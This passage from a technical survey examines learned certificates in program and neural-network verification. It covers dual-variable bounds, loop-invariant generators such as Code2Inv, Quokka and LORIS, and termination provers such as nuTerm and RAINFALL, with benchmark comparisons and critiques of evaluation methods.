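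The verifier α,β-CROWN combines both techniques. It typically searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds, and then splits the input range until it has an answer or runs out of time (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). It took first place in the 2026 verification competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). So the leading method still allows any choice of dual variables, but it optimises them directly instead of using a network to predict them.

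### The general condition

A learned component cannot make a verifier unsound if every output it can produce is a valid certificate, or if an exact calculation turns every output into one. In the example, any value of the number k is valid. The slope α is valid only between 0 and 1. With α = 2, for instance, the "lower" line would lie above ReLU for positive x. Clipping α to the range from 0 to 1 is an exact calculation that makes any output valid.

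*Neural Dual Bounds* (Vyas, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) builds a network whose outputs are all valid. The task is to find the highest-scoring combination of values in a probabilistic model, where the total score is a sum over small groups of variables. Suppose two groups share a variable that is 0 or 1. The first group scores 3 when the variable is 0, the second scores 2 when it is 1, and each scores nothing otherwise. The best total is 3, but maximising each group separately gives 5, because the shared variable can then take a different value in each group.

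To tighten this bound, the network outputs an amount for each value, and a fixed step adds it to one group's score for that value and subtracts it from the other's. An amount of −2 for the value 0 changes the scores to 1 and 0 in one group and 2 and 2 in the other, so the bound becomes 3. An amount of +4 gives 9, which is useless but still correct. In any real combination both groups use the same value, so the amounts cancel and the bound holds even if the weights are untrained or someone chose them to cause harm.

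Training affects only how tight the bounds are. On one image-segmentation model, Vyas and colleagues ran ten rounds of a standard bound-improving algorithm. The average distance from the best possible bound was 0.38 when the algorithm started from the network's output and 1.88 when it started from zeros. On several grid-shaped models, the network made almost no difference. In tests with an added constraint, one of the network's inputs reached 36, far beyond its training range. The bounds became looser but remained valid.

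Dvijotham and colleagues had argued that a network could not supply dual variables that have to satisfy constraints, because its outputs are only approximate. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024), in *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization*, get around this by correcting the output. Suppose a factory must buy at least 3 units and at most 10, at a cost of 2 each. The minimum cost is 6. A network proposes a dual variable y, which must not be negative, so the calculation replaces any negative y with 0. It then works out the remaining dual variables by formula, which gives the lower bound

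3y − 10·max(y − 2, 0).

The bound is 6 when y = 2, 3 when y = 1, and −15 when y = 5. A proposal of −4 becomes 0, which gives a bound of 0. None of these bounds exceeds the true cost. On larger problems, the method ran about 1,000 times faster than commercial solvers, with an average gap below 0.5 percent. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) applies the same completion step to the problem of deciding how much each power station should produce.

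Generate-and-check is also sound. In Li and Hai's *CASP* (2026), a model predicts which parts of an optimisation problem a solver can ignore, and a checker tests each prediction before the solver uses it. When the test problems differed from the training problems, using the predictions unchecked lost up to 26 percent of the best achievable value, and checking them first eliminated the loss. But a rejected prediction contributes nothing, whereas a poor dual variable still gives a bound, and the bound's gradient shows how to improve the variable.

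### Why a yes or no about a program is different

No known design achieves this for a network that answers only "holds" or "unknown" about programs. Suppose one did, so that no setting of its weights could produce "holds" for a faulty program. Stored weights have finitely many possible settings, so in principle we could try them all and answer "holds" if any setting does. That procedure would be a sound verifier without any training. The fixed part of the design would therefore already guarantee soundness, and training could only make the verifier faster.

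A one-bit output gives the fixed part nothing it can use to check the answer. To turn a wrong "holds" into "unknown", the fixed part would have to recognise that the answer is wrong, which is the original problem. If the network outputs a dual variable instead, the formula computes a valid upper bound from any value, although the bound may be very high. The verifier then answers yes or no by comparing that bound with the required limit.

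Feedforward networks are also easier to bound than general programs because they have a fixed number of layers, each with a simple formula, which gives a finite list of equations to drop. A loop in a program can run any number of times, so a proof about it needs an invariant. Most conditions a model might write are not invariants, and no general formula turns a wrong condition into a useful invariant.

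If the model writes its proposed invariant as a list of conditions, an exact procedure can partly repair it. The procedure deletes every condition that is false at the start, or that a pass through the loop might break when all the remaining conditions hold, and repeats this until no more conditions need deleting. For the loop that starts at 3 and adds 7, it would delete "x < 700" but keep "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7", which is enough to prove that x is never 700. The remaining conditions always form an invariant, although it may be too weak to prove anything. The procedure needs a solver, and it can safely delete any condition the solver can't settle.

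Some designs guarantee part of what a certificate requires. For example, a network that serves as a ranking function can be built so that it never outputs a negative value, but a checker must still confirm that the output falls with every pass through the loop.

### The formula can still be wrong

Soundness by construction covers the network's weights but not the code that evaluates the bound. Computers usually store numbers with limited precision, so they round the results of arithmetic. If the true value of ζ is slightly above zero and rounding moves it below, the verifier accepts a claim it has not proved. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, developed a search for inputs that violate robustness claims a verifier had accepted. One remedy is to round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, which makes the bounds slightly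 looser but keeps them valid for the network as computed in exact arithmetic.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tests verifiers on networks constructed to have a short proof of robustness, so the correct answers are known. In one construction, the right label's score is a positive constant plus an average of terms ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b greater than c, and all other scores are zero. No term can be negative, but a verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately may fail to prove this. The tests exposed an implementation bug and several numerical tolerance problems in popular verifiers.

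Tolerances can let two opposite answers both count as correct. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the permitted change to the input, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the input had to meet the limits exactly. If the network's output missed the values required for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use its answer to penalise tools that had proved the property.

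Formal proofs about verifiers have the same problem. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) uses the proof language Dafny to model the part of a network verifier that splits the input range. The model uses exact real numbers, but the tool's Python code uses rounded ones, so the researchers have to account for rounding separately.

Even a correctly rounded bound may not hold for the network that users run, because rounding can make a network's output depend on the order of its operations. In double precision, the standard 64-bit number format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks that detect such differences in the order or precision of operations and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier tested gave wrong results on these networks. Using exact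 arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because its proof would apply to the network computed without rounding, and users run the rounded version.

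## What have learned invariant generators achieved?

Most research on learned certificates for ordinary programs concerns loop invariants. An exact checker accepts or rejects each proposed invariant, so models differ in how often they find one strong enough to prove the assertion. On small numerical programs, the success rate has risen from about 80 percent in 2018 to nearly 100 percent. So far, learned invariants have mostly made proofs faster, and there is less evidence that they let us verify programs that conventional tools can't.

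### Learning from a checker's counterexamples

Some early learners did not take the program as input. They proposed a formula, received concrete values from a checker when it failed, and looked for another formula that fitted all the values received so far. *ICE* (Garg, Löding and colleagues, 2014) established what form these values should take.

The example loop starts at x = 3, adds 7 on each pass and must not end with x = 700. If a candidate is false at the start, the checker returns the state x = 3, which the invariant must include. If a candidate allows the loop to end with x = 700, the checker returns that state, which the invariant must exclude. The candidate "x != 700" includes 3 and excludes 700, but one pass can take x from 693 to 700, so the checker returns that pair of states. An invariant that includes 693 must also include 700, but the pair doesn't show whether 693 belongs in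 the invariant.

A learner that needs a yes or no for every state would have to guess a label for 693, and a wrong guess can rule out every correct invariant. An ICE learner keeps 693 and 700 as a pair, so 693 has to stay out because 700 does. But the next candidate, "x is neither 693 nor 700", fails on the pair 686 and 693, and each further fix of this kind fails on a pair 7 lower. To avoid this, the learner has to generalise to something like "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7".

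How well a learned invariant generator generalises depends on the formulas it can choose from. A 2016 version of ICE builds decision trees from comparisons such as x + y ≤ c, where c is a constant. An expert chose that form in advance, and it excludes remainders and even comparisons such as x + y ≤ z.

### One round of Code2Inv

Si, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Loop Invariants for Program Verification*, wanted to avoid such hand-picked forms. Their system, Code2Inv, has a neural network that reads the program and writes an invariant piece by piece. One of their examples is this program, where y can start as any integer:

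```
x = -50;
while (x < 0) {
    x = x + y;
    y = y + 1;
}
assert y > 0;
```

If y starts negative, x falls at first. But y rises by 1 on every pass, and x cannot reach 0 until y is positive. The invariant "x < 0 or y > 0" captures this. It is true at the start because x is −50. Each pass preserves it, because if y is negative then x + y stays negative, and otherwise y + 1 is positive. When the loop ends, x is no longer negative, so y must be positive.

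Suppose that Code2Inv has already stored seven counterexamples for this program: two about the start, two about a pass through the loop and three about the assertion. A round could then go like this:

1. Code2Inv turns the program into a graph of its variables, constants and operations. Each node gets a list of 128 numbers, which a graph neural network updates 20 times using the node's neighbours.
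2. The network writes a first comparison, "x < 0". A quick check looks for comparisons that are trivially true or false or that contradict earlier ones. Passing the check earns a reward of 0.5, while failing costs 4 and ends the round.
3. The network reads the graph again, giving more weight to the parts that seem relevant to what it has written so far. It adds "or y > −5" and stops.
4. Code2Inv tests "x < 0 or y > −5" on the stored counterexamples. The final reward adds up the share passed in each of the three groups, so it can be at most 3. This candidate passes all seven and scores 3, and only now does Code2Inv call Z3, an SMT solver.
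5. Z3 confirms the conditions about the start and the pass, but finds the state x = 0, y = −2. There the candidate is true, the loop has ended and the assertion is false. Code2Inv stores this counterexample. The candidate now passes three of the four about the assertion, so its reward falls to 2.75.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights so that choices with higher rewards become more likely, and the next round begins.

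If a later round replaces "y > −5" with "y > 0", Z3 accepts the invariant and the search ends. Code2Inv found an invariant for this program after 26 calls to Z3, whereas LoopInvGen, a conventional tool, crashed after 1,119.

The partial rewards in steps 4 and 5 matter because Z3 can only accept or refute a whole formula. Nearly all formulas are wrong, so a network that learned from Z3's answer alone would almost never be rewarded. When Si and colleagues removed the stored counterexamples, Code2Inv solved 94 programs instead of 106, and the largest number of Z3 calls it needed for any program rose from 276 to about 147,000.

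The paper calls Code2Inv "end-to-end", meaning that no person designs the features or supplies example invariants. Verification still depends on Z3, which determines whether to accept each invariant the network proposes.

With up to 12 hours per program, Code2Inv solved 106 of 133 small benchmark programs. The decision-tree version of ICE solved 100, LoopInvGen 77 and a system based on random search 73. (Later papers often credit Code2Inv with 92, its result with a one-hour limit.) The network started untrained on each program and learned only from its mistakes on that program, so its score reflects its search method more than any knowledge of what invariants tend to look like. Si and colleagues also tested whether training carries over between programs, using copies of the solved programs with irrelevant variables added. A network trained on some of the copies needed fewer Z3 calls on the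 rest, but its advantage shrank as the number of irrelevant variables grew.

### Fitting a formula to recorded runs

*CLN2INV* (Ryan, Wong and colleagues, 2019) trained networks on execution traces, which list the values of the variables as a program runs. In the paper's example, t starts at 10 and u at 0, and each pass lowers t by 1 and raises u by 2 until t is 0. The trace is (10, 0), (9, 2), (8, 4) and so on. To prove that u ends at 20, we need the invariant 2t + u = 20.

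Gradient descent can't tune an ordinary formula, because a small change to a coefficient usually leaves "true" true and "false" false. A *continuous logic network* therefore gives each comparison a smooth score between 0 and 1. The score for a ≥ b is

1 / (1 + e^(−B(a − b + ε))),

where B controls how sharply the score drops and ε is a small tolerance. One way to score a = b is to multiply the scores of a ≥ b and a ≤ b. With B = 20 and ε = 0.2, the equation then scores 0.96 when the two sides are equal, 0.12 when they differ by 0.3 and almost zero when they differ by 1. Training starts from a template such as pt + qu = r and adjusts p, q and r until every recorded state scores close to 1. Those weights are the coefficients of the formula, so we can read the invariant straight off the network.

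Ryan and colleagues prove that their scoring is "sound", meaning that the smooth score approaches the formula's ordinary truth value as the comparisons get sharper. Verifiers use the word in a different sense, and the formula itself may still be wrong. A network trained on the run of the adding-7 loop with n = 20 could learn "x ≤ 24", which is true of every recorded state but false for larger n, so the learned formula still needs an exact check.

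CLN2INV solved all 124 Code2Inv problems that Ryan and colleagues consider solvable. It averaged 1.1 seconds per problem, more than 40 times faster than LoopInvGen. It needs a suitable template, and the proof that training finds the best coefficients covers only formulas that join linear equations with "and". *Learning Nonlinear Loop Invariants with Gated Continuous Logic Networks* (2020) extended the approach to nonlinear invariants.

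### Did reasoning models solve all 133?

Language models need neither a template nor recorded runs. In *Loop Invariant Generation*, Bharti, Jha and colleagues (2025) gave three OpenAI reasoning models the 133 Code2Inv programs. Z3 checked each proposed invariant, and if it found a counterexample, the model received it and tried again, up to five times. All three models solved every program. The largest, o1, needed only one proposal for each, while o3-mini needed one for 95 programs, two for 28, three for 8 and four for 2.

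This seems hard to reconcile with Ryan and colleagues' count of 124 solvable problems. If the other nine have no adequate invariant, a correct checker has to reject every proposal for them. Bharti and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, and they give the previous best as 107, although CLN2INV had reached 124 six years earlier.

The checking step may be at fault. An SMT solver proves a condition by showing that its negation is impossible. The template printed in the paper puts the negations of all three conditions into one query, which tests whether all three can fail together. If any one condition held, Z3 would report that this is impossible, and the system would accept the invariant even if the other two failed. Elsewhere the paper describes three separate checks, which would be correct. But one of its worked examples also looks wrong. The accepted invariant includes i ≥ 1 and i ≤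 size + 1, which together imply that size is not negative. Unless the program guarantees this, the invariant is false at the start for size = −2, the value in the counterexample that led to the repair.

These programs are close to solved either way, with 124 as the safer figure.

### Quokka's two queries

Several systems built between 2023 and 2025 processed a language model's output heavily. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Loopy, which collects candidate conditions and applies Houdini, the procedure described earlier that deletes conditions until the rest form an invariant. Loopy also asks the model to repair failures. Lemur, by Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, works recursively. If a proposed condition would prove the assertion but the verifier can't confirm the condition within 30 seconds, Lemur makes the condition a new goal and asks the model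 for further conditions to prove it.

Wei and colleagues designed Quokka to test whether better models make this machinery unnecessary. The model picks one loop and proposes one condition q for the place where each pass begins. A conventional verifier, UAutomizer, then works on two queries in parallel:

- Is q true every time a run reaches that place?
- Does the assertion hold if we stop any run that reaches the place with q false?

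Quokka combines the answers by a fixed rule:

| Is q always true? | Does the assertion hold, assuming q? | Verdict on the assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Any answer | Fails | Fails |
| Any other combination | | Unknown |

Wei and colleagues prove that these verdicts are correct if UAutomizer's are. If both answers are "holds", then q is true on every run, so stopping the runs where q is false stops none of them. The second query therefore covers every run of the original program, and the assertion holds on all of them. If the second answer is "fails", some run breaks the assertion without first making q false. That run is also a run of the original program, so the assertion fails there too, even if q is not an invariant.

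The proof holds regardless of where q came from, provided that inserting q doesn't change the program's behaviour. Quokka therefore first rejects any proposal that would change a variable, such as "x = 3" where the model should have written "x == 3".

The first query is more lenient than the textbook rule, which requires that a single pass through the loop preserve the invariant. In Quokka, q only has to be true, and UAutomizer may find any extra facts it needs to prove it. The model may propose the assertion itself as q, but then the first query is as hard as the original problem.

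### Speed or reach?

Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 SV-COMP programs that average 52 lines. A program counts as extra in the table if Quokka solved it within the time limit and UAutomizer alone did not.

| Model | Verified invariants | Extra programs, 60-second limit | Extra programs, 500-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 342 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 419 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 487 | 13 | 1 |
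| Qwen2.5-72B | 500 | 11 | 0 |
| o3 | 550 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 620 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 694 | 15 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 21 | 1 |

UAutomizer confirmed GPT-5.2's invariant for 82 percent of the programs. But the invariants added only 21 solved programs with a 60-second time limit and one with a 500-second limit, so UAutomizer could solve at least 20 of the 21 by itself given a few more minutes. Similarly, when Wei and colleagues replaced UAutomizer with another verifier, ESBMC, GPT-5.2 added 30 solved programs at 60 seconds and one at 500.

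More proposals helped, mostly at short time limits. When GPT-5.2 made eight proposals per program and Quokka kept the fastest, Quokka solved 41 more programs at a limit of 30 seconds, 25 more at 60 seconds, 7 more at 250 seconds and 3 more at 500 seconds.

However, this benchmark can't show much about whether language models help solve additional programs, because Wei and colleagues wanted to measure speed and so focused on programs that UAutomizer can already solve. They also tried 47 programs that the Lemur project's developers had chosen because UAutomizer fails on them even when given ten minutes. Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 24 of these. Lemur itself solved 12 of 50 other programs that Wei and colleagues drew at random from UAutomizer's failures. So language models do help with some programs that UAutomizer fails to solve, though a different conventional verifier might have solved some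 of them too.

The choice of baseline can make a learned system look better than it is. On Loopy's own set of 469 programs, Loopy solved 403 in ten minutes and UAutomizer alone solved 413. On the 316 programs of a similar system, LaM4Inv, both solved 299, but UAutomizer needed only ten seconds per program.

Why do so many correct invariants contribute so little? Wei and colleagues read through 50 cases in which the verifier had run out of time:

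| What the model had proposed | Cases |
|---|---|
| The assertion itself, or nearly | 23 |
| A trivial fact, such as a simple bound | 9 |
| A false condition | 7 |
| A correct condition for a program whose assertion is false | 6 |
| A strong invariant that the verifier still couldn't use in time | 5 |

In one program the assertion is y² − 2x + y = 0, and the model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same equation rearranged. Few of these proposals were false, but most did not serve an invariant's purpose of breaking the proof into easier parts.

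### Can models repair a wrong invariant?

*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 210 problems known to have an invariant. With 50 tries per problem, GPT-4o solved 40 percent from a bare prompt, 49 percent with instructions, and 76 percent with two solved examples of similar problems. Instructions and examples together gave 78 percent, the paper's headline figure, but this excludes the 53 percent of combined prompts that were too long for the model.

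The examples may also have given away some answers, so GPT-4o may partly have been copying solutions. Akhond and colleagues took the examples from the same dataset as the problems, choosing the ones with the most similar structure. In one pair shown in the paper, the problem and its example have the same starting values and loop, and differ only in one part of the final condition.

GPT-4o was much worse at repair. It fixed 6 percent of 420 wrong invariants when the prompt named the failed condition and 16 percent when the prompt also gave the values that caused the failure. The 16 percent isn't directly comparable with the 78 percent, because it appears to count one attempt per invariant, while the 78 percent counts a problem as solved if any of 50 tries succeeds. In one case, GPT-4o fixed one counterexample at a time, the same problem as excluding 693, then 686, then 679. The invariant failed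 for n = −1, so GPT-4o changed it to handle that value, and it failed for n = −2. The next version handled −2 but failed for something else, and eventually GPT-4o returned to its first answer.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, look for the mistake in the model's own argument rather than relying on a single bad state, which doesn't show why the invariant is too weak. In their example, a starts at 0, and a loop counts j from 1 to m, raising or lowering a by 1 each time. The task is to prove that a ends between −m and m. GPT-4o's proposed invariant was that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, j is at least 1 and m is positive. These conditions are all true, but they allow a state with m = 1, j = 5 and a = 4, where the loop has ended and a is greater than m.

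Their tool, LORIS, then goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a proof, in ordinary language, of the condition that failed. Here one step of the proof argues that j is greater than m when the loop ends, so j equals m + 1.
2. A second session with a language model translates each step into a logical implication, such as "if j > m then j = m + 1".
3. An SMT solver checks each implication and finds that this one is false.
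4. LORIS tells the first model which step is wrong and why, and asks for new invariants. GPT-4o added j ≤ m + 1, which completed the proof.

The translation step is unreliable. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found that 18 were wrong. Sistla and colleagues used a similar translation to decide whether to accept a model's verdict, so a translation error there could lead to accepting a false one. In LORIS, an error can only produce a misleading hint, because a conventional verifier, Frama-C, must still accept the final invariants.

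With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 single-loop programs in at least one of five runs, compared with 414 for LaM4Inv and 409 for another system, Clause2Inv, using the same model. For 140 of the 445, GPT-4.1's first proposal was wrong in all five runs, and LORIS found a solution only after rounds of feedback. GPT-4.1 might also have solved some of the 140 with a few more tries and no feedback, but the evaluation doesn't include that comparison.

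LORIS does worst when the model has misunderstood the whole program. In one failure, the program had a branch containing `y = -y` that could never run, but seeing this requires several facts about different variables. GPT-4.1 assumed that y could become negative, and the feedback led it to patch its reasoning about negative values instead of dropping the assumption.

### Training on cleaner invariants

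Conventional verifiers find thousands of invariants that can serve as training data, but training models on them helped little at first. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on invariants from UAutomizer, and the number of verified invariants it produced rose only from 419 to 431.

Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, blame the form of the training data. One of their programs starts with x = 0 and y = 100, then repeatedly adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y until y is no longer positive. The goal is to prove that x ends up larger than y. UAutomizer's invariant for this loop consists of 21 cases joined by "or", such as "x ≥ 48 and y ≥ 16". It is correct, but its numbers have no visible pattern for a model to learn. The equation 5x + 3y = 300 is also an invariant of the loop, and it is enough to prove the goal.

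The Wonda pipeline also uses generate-and-check, in this case to produce training data. It first removes redundant brackets, type conversions and trivially true parts from the invariants. A language model then proposes up to four simpler versions of each long invariant, and UAutomizer checks whether each version is correct and still proves the assertion.

The table gives the share of programs for which Qwen3-4B, a small model, proposed a correct invariant:

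| Training data | 239 easier programs | 123 harder programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 23% |
| Raw invariants | 27% | 29% |
| Invariants cleaned by Wonda | 51% | 44% |

Pinto and colleagues also measured the time saved on the harder programs by running UAutomizer on the original problem alongside the two queries and taking the first conclusive answer. UAutomizer alone took 193 seconds on average. With the trained Qwen3-4B, the average fell to 166 seconds, close to the 163 seconds with the far larger GPT-5.2.

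Learned invariants helped less with programs that UAutomizer could not resolve on its own. UAutomizer timed out on 20 of the harder programs. GPT-5.2's invariants resolved two or three of these per run, and those from the best small model resolved two to four. This may be partly because a model that learns from UAutomizer's proofs is trained only on programs that UAutomizer can already verify.

### Short programs that have been public for years

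The benchmark programs are much simpler than the software people most want to verify. LaM4Inv's programs average 18 lines and Loopy's 25. LORIS's 460 programs each have one function and one loop, and none uses arrays or pointers. Real code often needs several invariants that depend on each other. In a nested loop, for instance, we may be able to prove the inner loop's invariant only after strengthening the outer loop's.

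Some evidence goes beyond single numerical loops. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports correct invariants for all 110 Dafny programs in a set that includes programs with arrays and nested loops. Quokka solved 353 programs that Lemur did not, and about a third of those have more than one loop.

The same programs also recur across benchmarks. Code2Inv's 133 programs came from two earlier collections and a 2017 competition. Loopy's developers included them in a larger set, and LORIS's main benchmark draws on that set. Many of these programs are very likely in current models' training data. Wei and colleagues reasonably reply that SV-COMP publishes its programs without invariants, so training on a program doesn't reveal the answer. But the training data could still include solutions from papers or other tools' repositories.

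Overlap between the benchmarks and the training data is less harmful here than for learned verdicts. A memorized invariant proves as much as a newly derived one, because the checker applies the same conditions to both. But the overlap makes benchmark results a less reliable guide to performance on new code, where a model that reproduces memorized invariants may do much worse.

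## What have learned termination provers achieved?

To prove that a loop ends, a termination prover needs a ranking function, a quantity that falls with every pass and cannot fall forever. Conventional provers usually fix the form of this function in advance, for example a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, and then solve for the weights. They find nothing if no function of that form works. Learned provers can search a wider range of functions, and an exact checker still accepts or rejects each candidate. The evidence that learning lets a verifier prove more is stronger for termination than for invariants.

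### A small network as the ranking function

Take the loop `while (x < y || x < z) x++`, where `||` means "or" and x, y and z can start as any integers. It stops once x has caught up with both y and z. No weighted sum of the variables is a ranking function for this loop. For example, y + z − x falls by 1 on every pass, but there is no lower limit that holds for every y and z. The following function does work:

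f = max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0)

Neither term can rise or go below zero. A pass happens only if x is less than y or less than z, so at least one term is positive and falls by 1.

Each term is a ReLU of a weighted sum, which makes f a neural network with two hidden units. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2022), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, built a tool, νTerm, that trains such networks and then checks them:

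1. νTerm runs the program on random inputs and records the variables each time execution returns to the top of the loop. One run might give (x, y, z) = (5, −3, 10), then (6, −3, 10), and so on up to (10, −3, 10).
2. It trains the network on every pair of consecutive states. The loss for a pair is max(f(after) − f(before) + 1, 0), which is zero only if the output falls by at least 1.
3. It translates the loop and the trained network into a formula and uses the SMT solver Z3 to look for any state from which a pass fails to lower the output by 1. If there is none, the network is a ranking function.

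Suppose the network has so far learned only max(y − x, 0). On the run above it outputs 0 every time, so each of the five pairs adds 1 to the loss. On another run, from (−2, 3, −5) to (3, 3, −5), the output falls from 5 to 0, so its five pairs add nothing. The average loss over the ten pairs is therefore 0.5, and training can reduce it by using the other hidden unit for z − x. With both terms, the output falls from 5 to 0 on both runs.

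The last layer adds up ReLU outputs using fixed, non-negative weights and no constant term, so its output cannot go below zero and the loss does not have to enforce a lower bound.

The table shows how many programs each tool proved to terminate, with a time limit of 60 seconds per program. νTerm used seven hidden units and 1,000 sample runs, and its figures are averages over five attempts.

| Programs | νTerm | AProVE | Ultimate | DynamiTe |
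|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 from two existing collections | 84.2 | 98 | 95 | 77 |
| 14 written by the researchers | 13 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The researchers wrote the 14 programs with "or" and products in the loop conditions, which they expected conventional tools to find difficult. On the existing programs, νTerm performed worse than AProVE and Ultimate (the family of tools that includes UAutomizer). So in 2022, a learned ranking function could usefully supplement conventional provers but not replace them.

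νTerm failed on some programs because it had too little data to learn from. The loop `while (x > 0) x = -2*x + 10` makes more than one pass only if x starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so random runs provide little data about it. νTerm failed on another program because the ranking function depends on whether a number is even, which the kind of network it uses can't express.

A third kind of failure involves invariants. Take this program:

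```
j = i;
while (i < 100) {
    i++;
    j = i;
}
```

At the top of the loop, i and j are always equal, so training may produce max(100 − j, 0), which decreases on every real pass. But Z3 also checks the state i = 0, j = 200, from which a pass raises the output from 0 to 99. To exclude this state, the checker needs the invariant i = j. νTerm looks for invariants only among conditions it can extract from the program's text, such as those in its `if` statements, so it can reject a correct function.

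### A candidate that passes every test

The loop `while (x*x*x < y) x++` shows why the check matters. One candidate ranking function is max(y − x, 0). If x starts as a non-negative integer, it never exceeds its cube, so x is less than y whenever the loop body runs. The candidate is therefore at least 1 before each iteration and falls by 1 during it. Training on such runs gives a loss of zero, however many we add.

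If the loop starts from x = −2 and y = −7, it makes a pass, because the cube of −2 is −8, which is less than −7. The difference y − x is −5 before the pass and −6 after it, so the candidate max(y − x, 0) is 0 both times. The loop then stops, because the cube of −1 is −1, which is not less than −7. The program terminates, but the candidate does not prove it, because its value does not decrease during the pass.

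The function max(y − x, 0) + max(−x, 0) works from every starting state. If x is negative, the second term falls by 1, and otherwise the first does.

Giacobbe and colleagues report that νTerm learned and verified max(y − x, 0) for this loop in less than a second. They don't say how x and y are initialized, which can determine whether the certificate is valid. In similar programs from their benchmark, the counter starts at 0. νTerm's checker considers only states that satisfy the invariants it has confirmed, so if x starts at 0 and the checker has the invariant x ≥ 0, the result is correct. If x can start at any value, the function is not a ranking function, and a correct checker would find a counterexample such as x = −2, y = −7.

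### Language models that write ranking functions

Language models can write a ranking function as an ordinary expression, without sample runs. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, present a tool called RAINFALL that works this way. Their main example is the mirror image of the Code2Inv program:

```
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
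}
```

Again x and y can start anywhere. If y starts negative, x rises at first, so x alone is not a ranking function. For instance, from x = 1 and y = −2, x goes 1, 3, 4, 4, 3, 1, −2, while −y goes 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −4. The pair (−y, x) is a *multiphase* ranking function because −y falls until it is negative, and then x falls until the loop ends.

RAINFALL also accepts *lexicographic* ranking functions, which are ordered lists of quantities. When an earlier quantity falls, the later ones may rise, as the seconds do when a countdown goes from 2:00 to 1:59. No quantity may be negative while the loop is running.

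RAINFALL marks four places in the program and asks the model to fill them in:

1. Before the loop, the model declares variables for the old and new values of each quantity, here −y and x.
2. At the start of each pass, it copies the new values into the old ones.
3. At the end of the pass, it recomputes the new values.
4. After that, it adds assertions that the quantities have fallen in the required way, that they were not negative while they were supposed to be counting down, and that the loop condition is false once they run out.

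If these assertions hold on every run, the loop terminates, so a conventional verifier can try to prove termination by checking them.

The model returns the whole program, so RAINFALL has to check more than the assertions. It applies three checks, and Li and colleagues give a candidate that fails each one:

- **The program is unchanged.** RAINFALL removes the inserted code and compares the rest with the original. One candidate had replaced `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`. Its ranking function, x, was valid for the altered program and useless for the real one. RAINFALL also rejects inserted expressions that could change the program's own variables.
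- **No condition is missing.** One candidate used the correct pair (−y, x) but left out the requirement that x fall once −y is negative. A loop in which x grows forever could have satisfied the assertions that remained.
- **The assertions hold on every run.** UAutomizer refuted the pair (−y, x − 2) with the state x = 1, y = 1. The loop still makes a pass there, although both quantities are already −1.

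When a candidate fails, RAINFALL sends it back to the model with the reason, such as the altered line or UAutomizer's counterexample. The model can try again up to five times. After the counterexample to (−y, x − 2), the model returned (−y, x), which passed all three checks.

### 333 of 358 programs

Li and colleagues ran RAINFALL with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two collections of C programs, all of which terminate. Each tool had up to 30 minutes per program.

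| Tool | Programs proved, of 358 | Average time for those |
|---|---|---|
| RAINFALL | 333 | 57 seconds |
| Loopy | 314 | 201 seconds |
| PROTON 2.1 | 311 | 139 seconds |
| UAutomizer | 283 | 8 seconds |
| AProVE | 282 | 21 seconds |
| PROTON's language model alone | 15 | 55 seconds |

RAINFALL and PROTON together solved 346. The two collections overlap, so the 358 include some programs twice.

PROTON is the natural comparison because it won the termination category at SV-COMP 2026, ahead of UAutomizer and AProVE. Most of PROTON is a conventional tool that examines runs up to a limited length. For programs this part can't solve, version 2.1 adds Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters that PROTON's developers fine-tuned to propose ranking functions. Without fine-tuning, the model failed even on trivial programs. With fine-tuning, it solved 15 of the 358, all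 of which the rest of PROTON could already solve. PROTON's win is therefore little evidence for learned ranking functions. Sultan and colleagues also pointed out that its "terminates" verdicts are not always proofs, so some of the 311, and of the joint 346, may be unproven.

The comparison with UAutomizer is more informative because UAutomizer is also RAINFALL's checker. On one of the two collections, UAutomizer alone proved 116 of the 170 programs, and RAINFALL proved those and another 45. That is a much larger gain than Quokka's invariants gave UAutomizer, although Quokka's benchmark consisted mostly of programs UAutomizer could already solve.

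Of the 170 programs, RAINFALL proved termination for four that UAutomizer, AProVE and two other conventional tools could not handle. One needed a lexicographic function with four parts. Another needed only the weighted sum N − x + 4 − 4z, a form that conventional provers have handled for decades. Evidently, conventional tools do not fail only when the right function has an unusual form.

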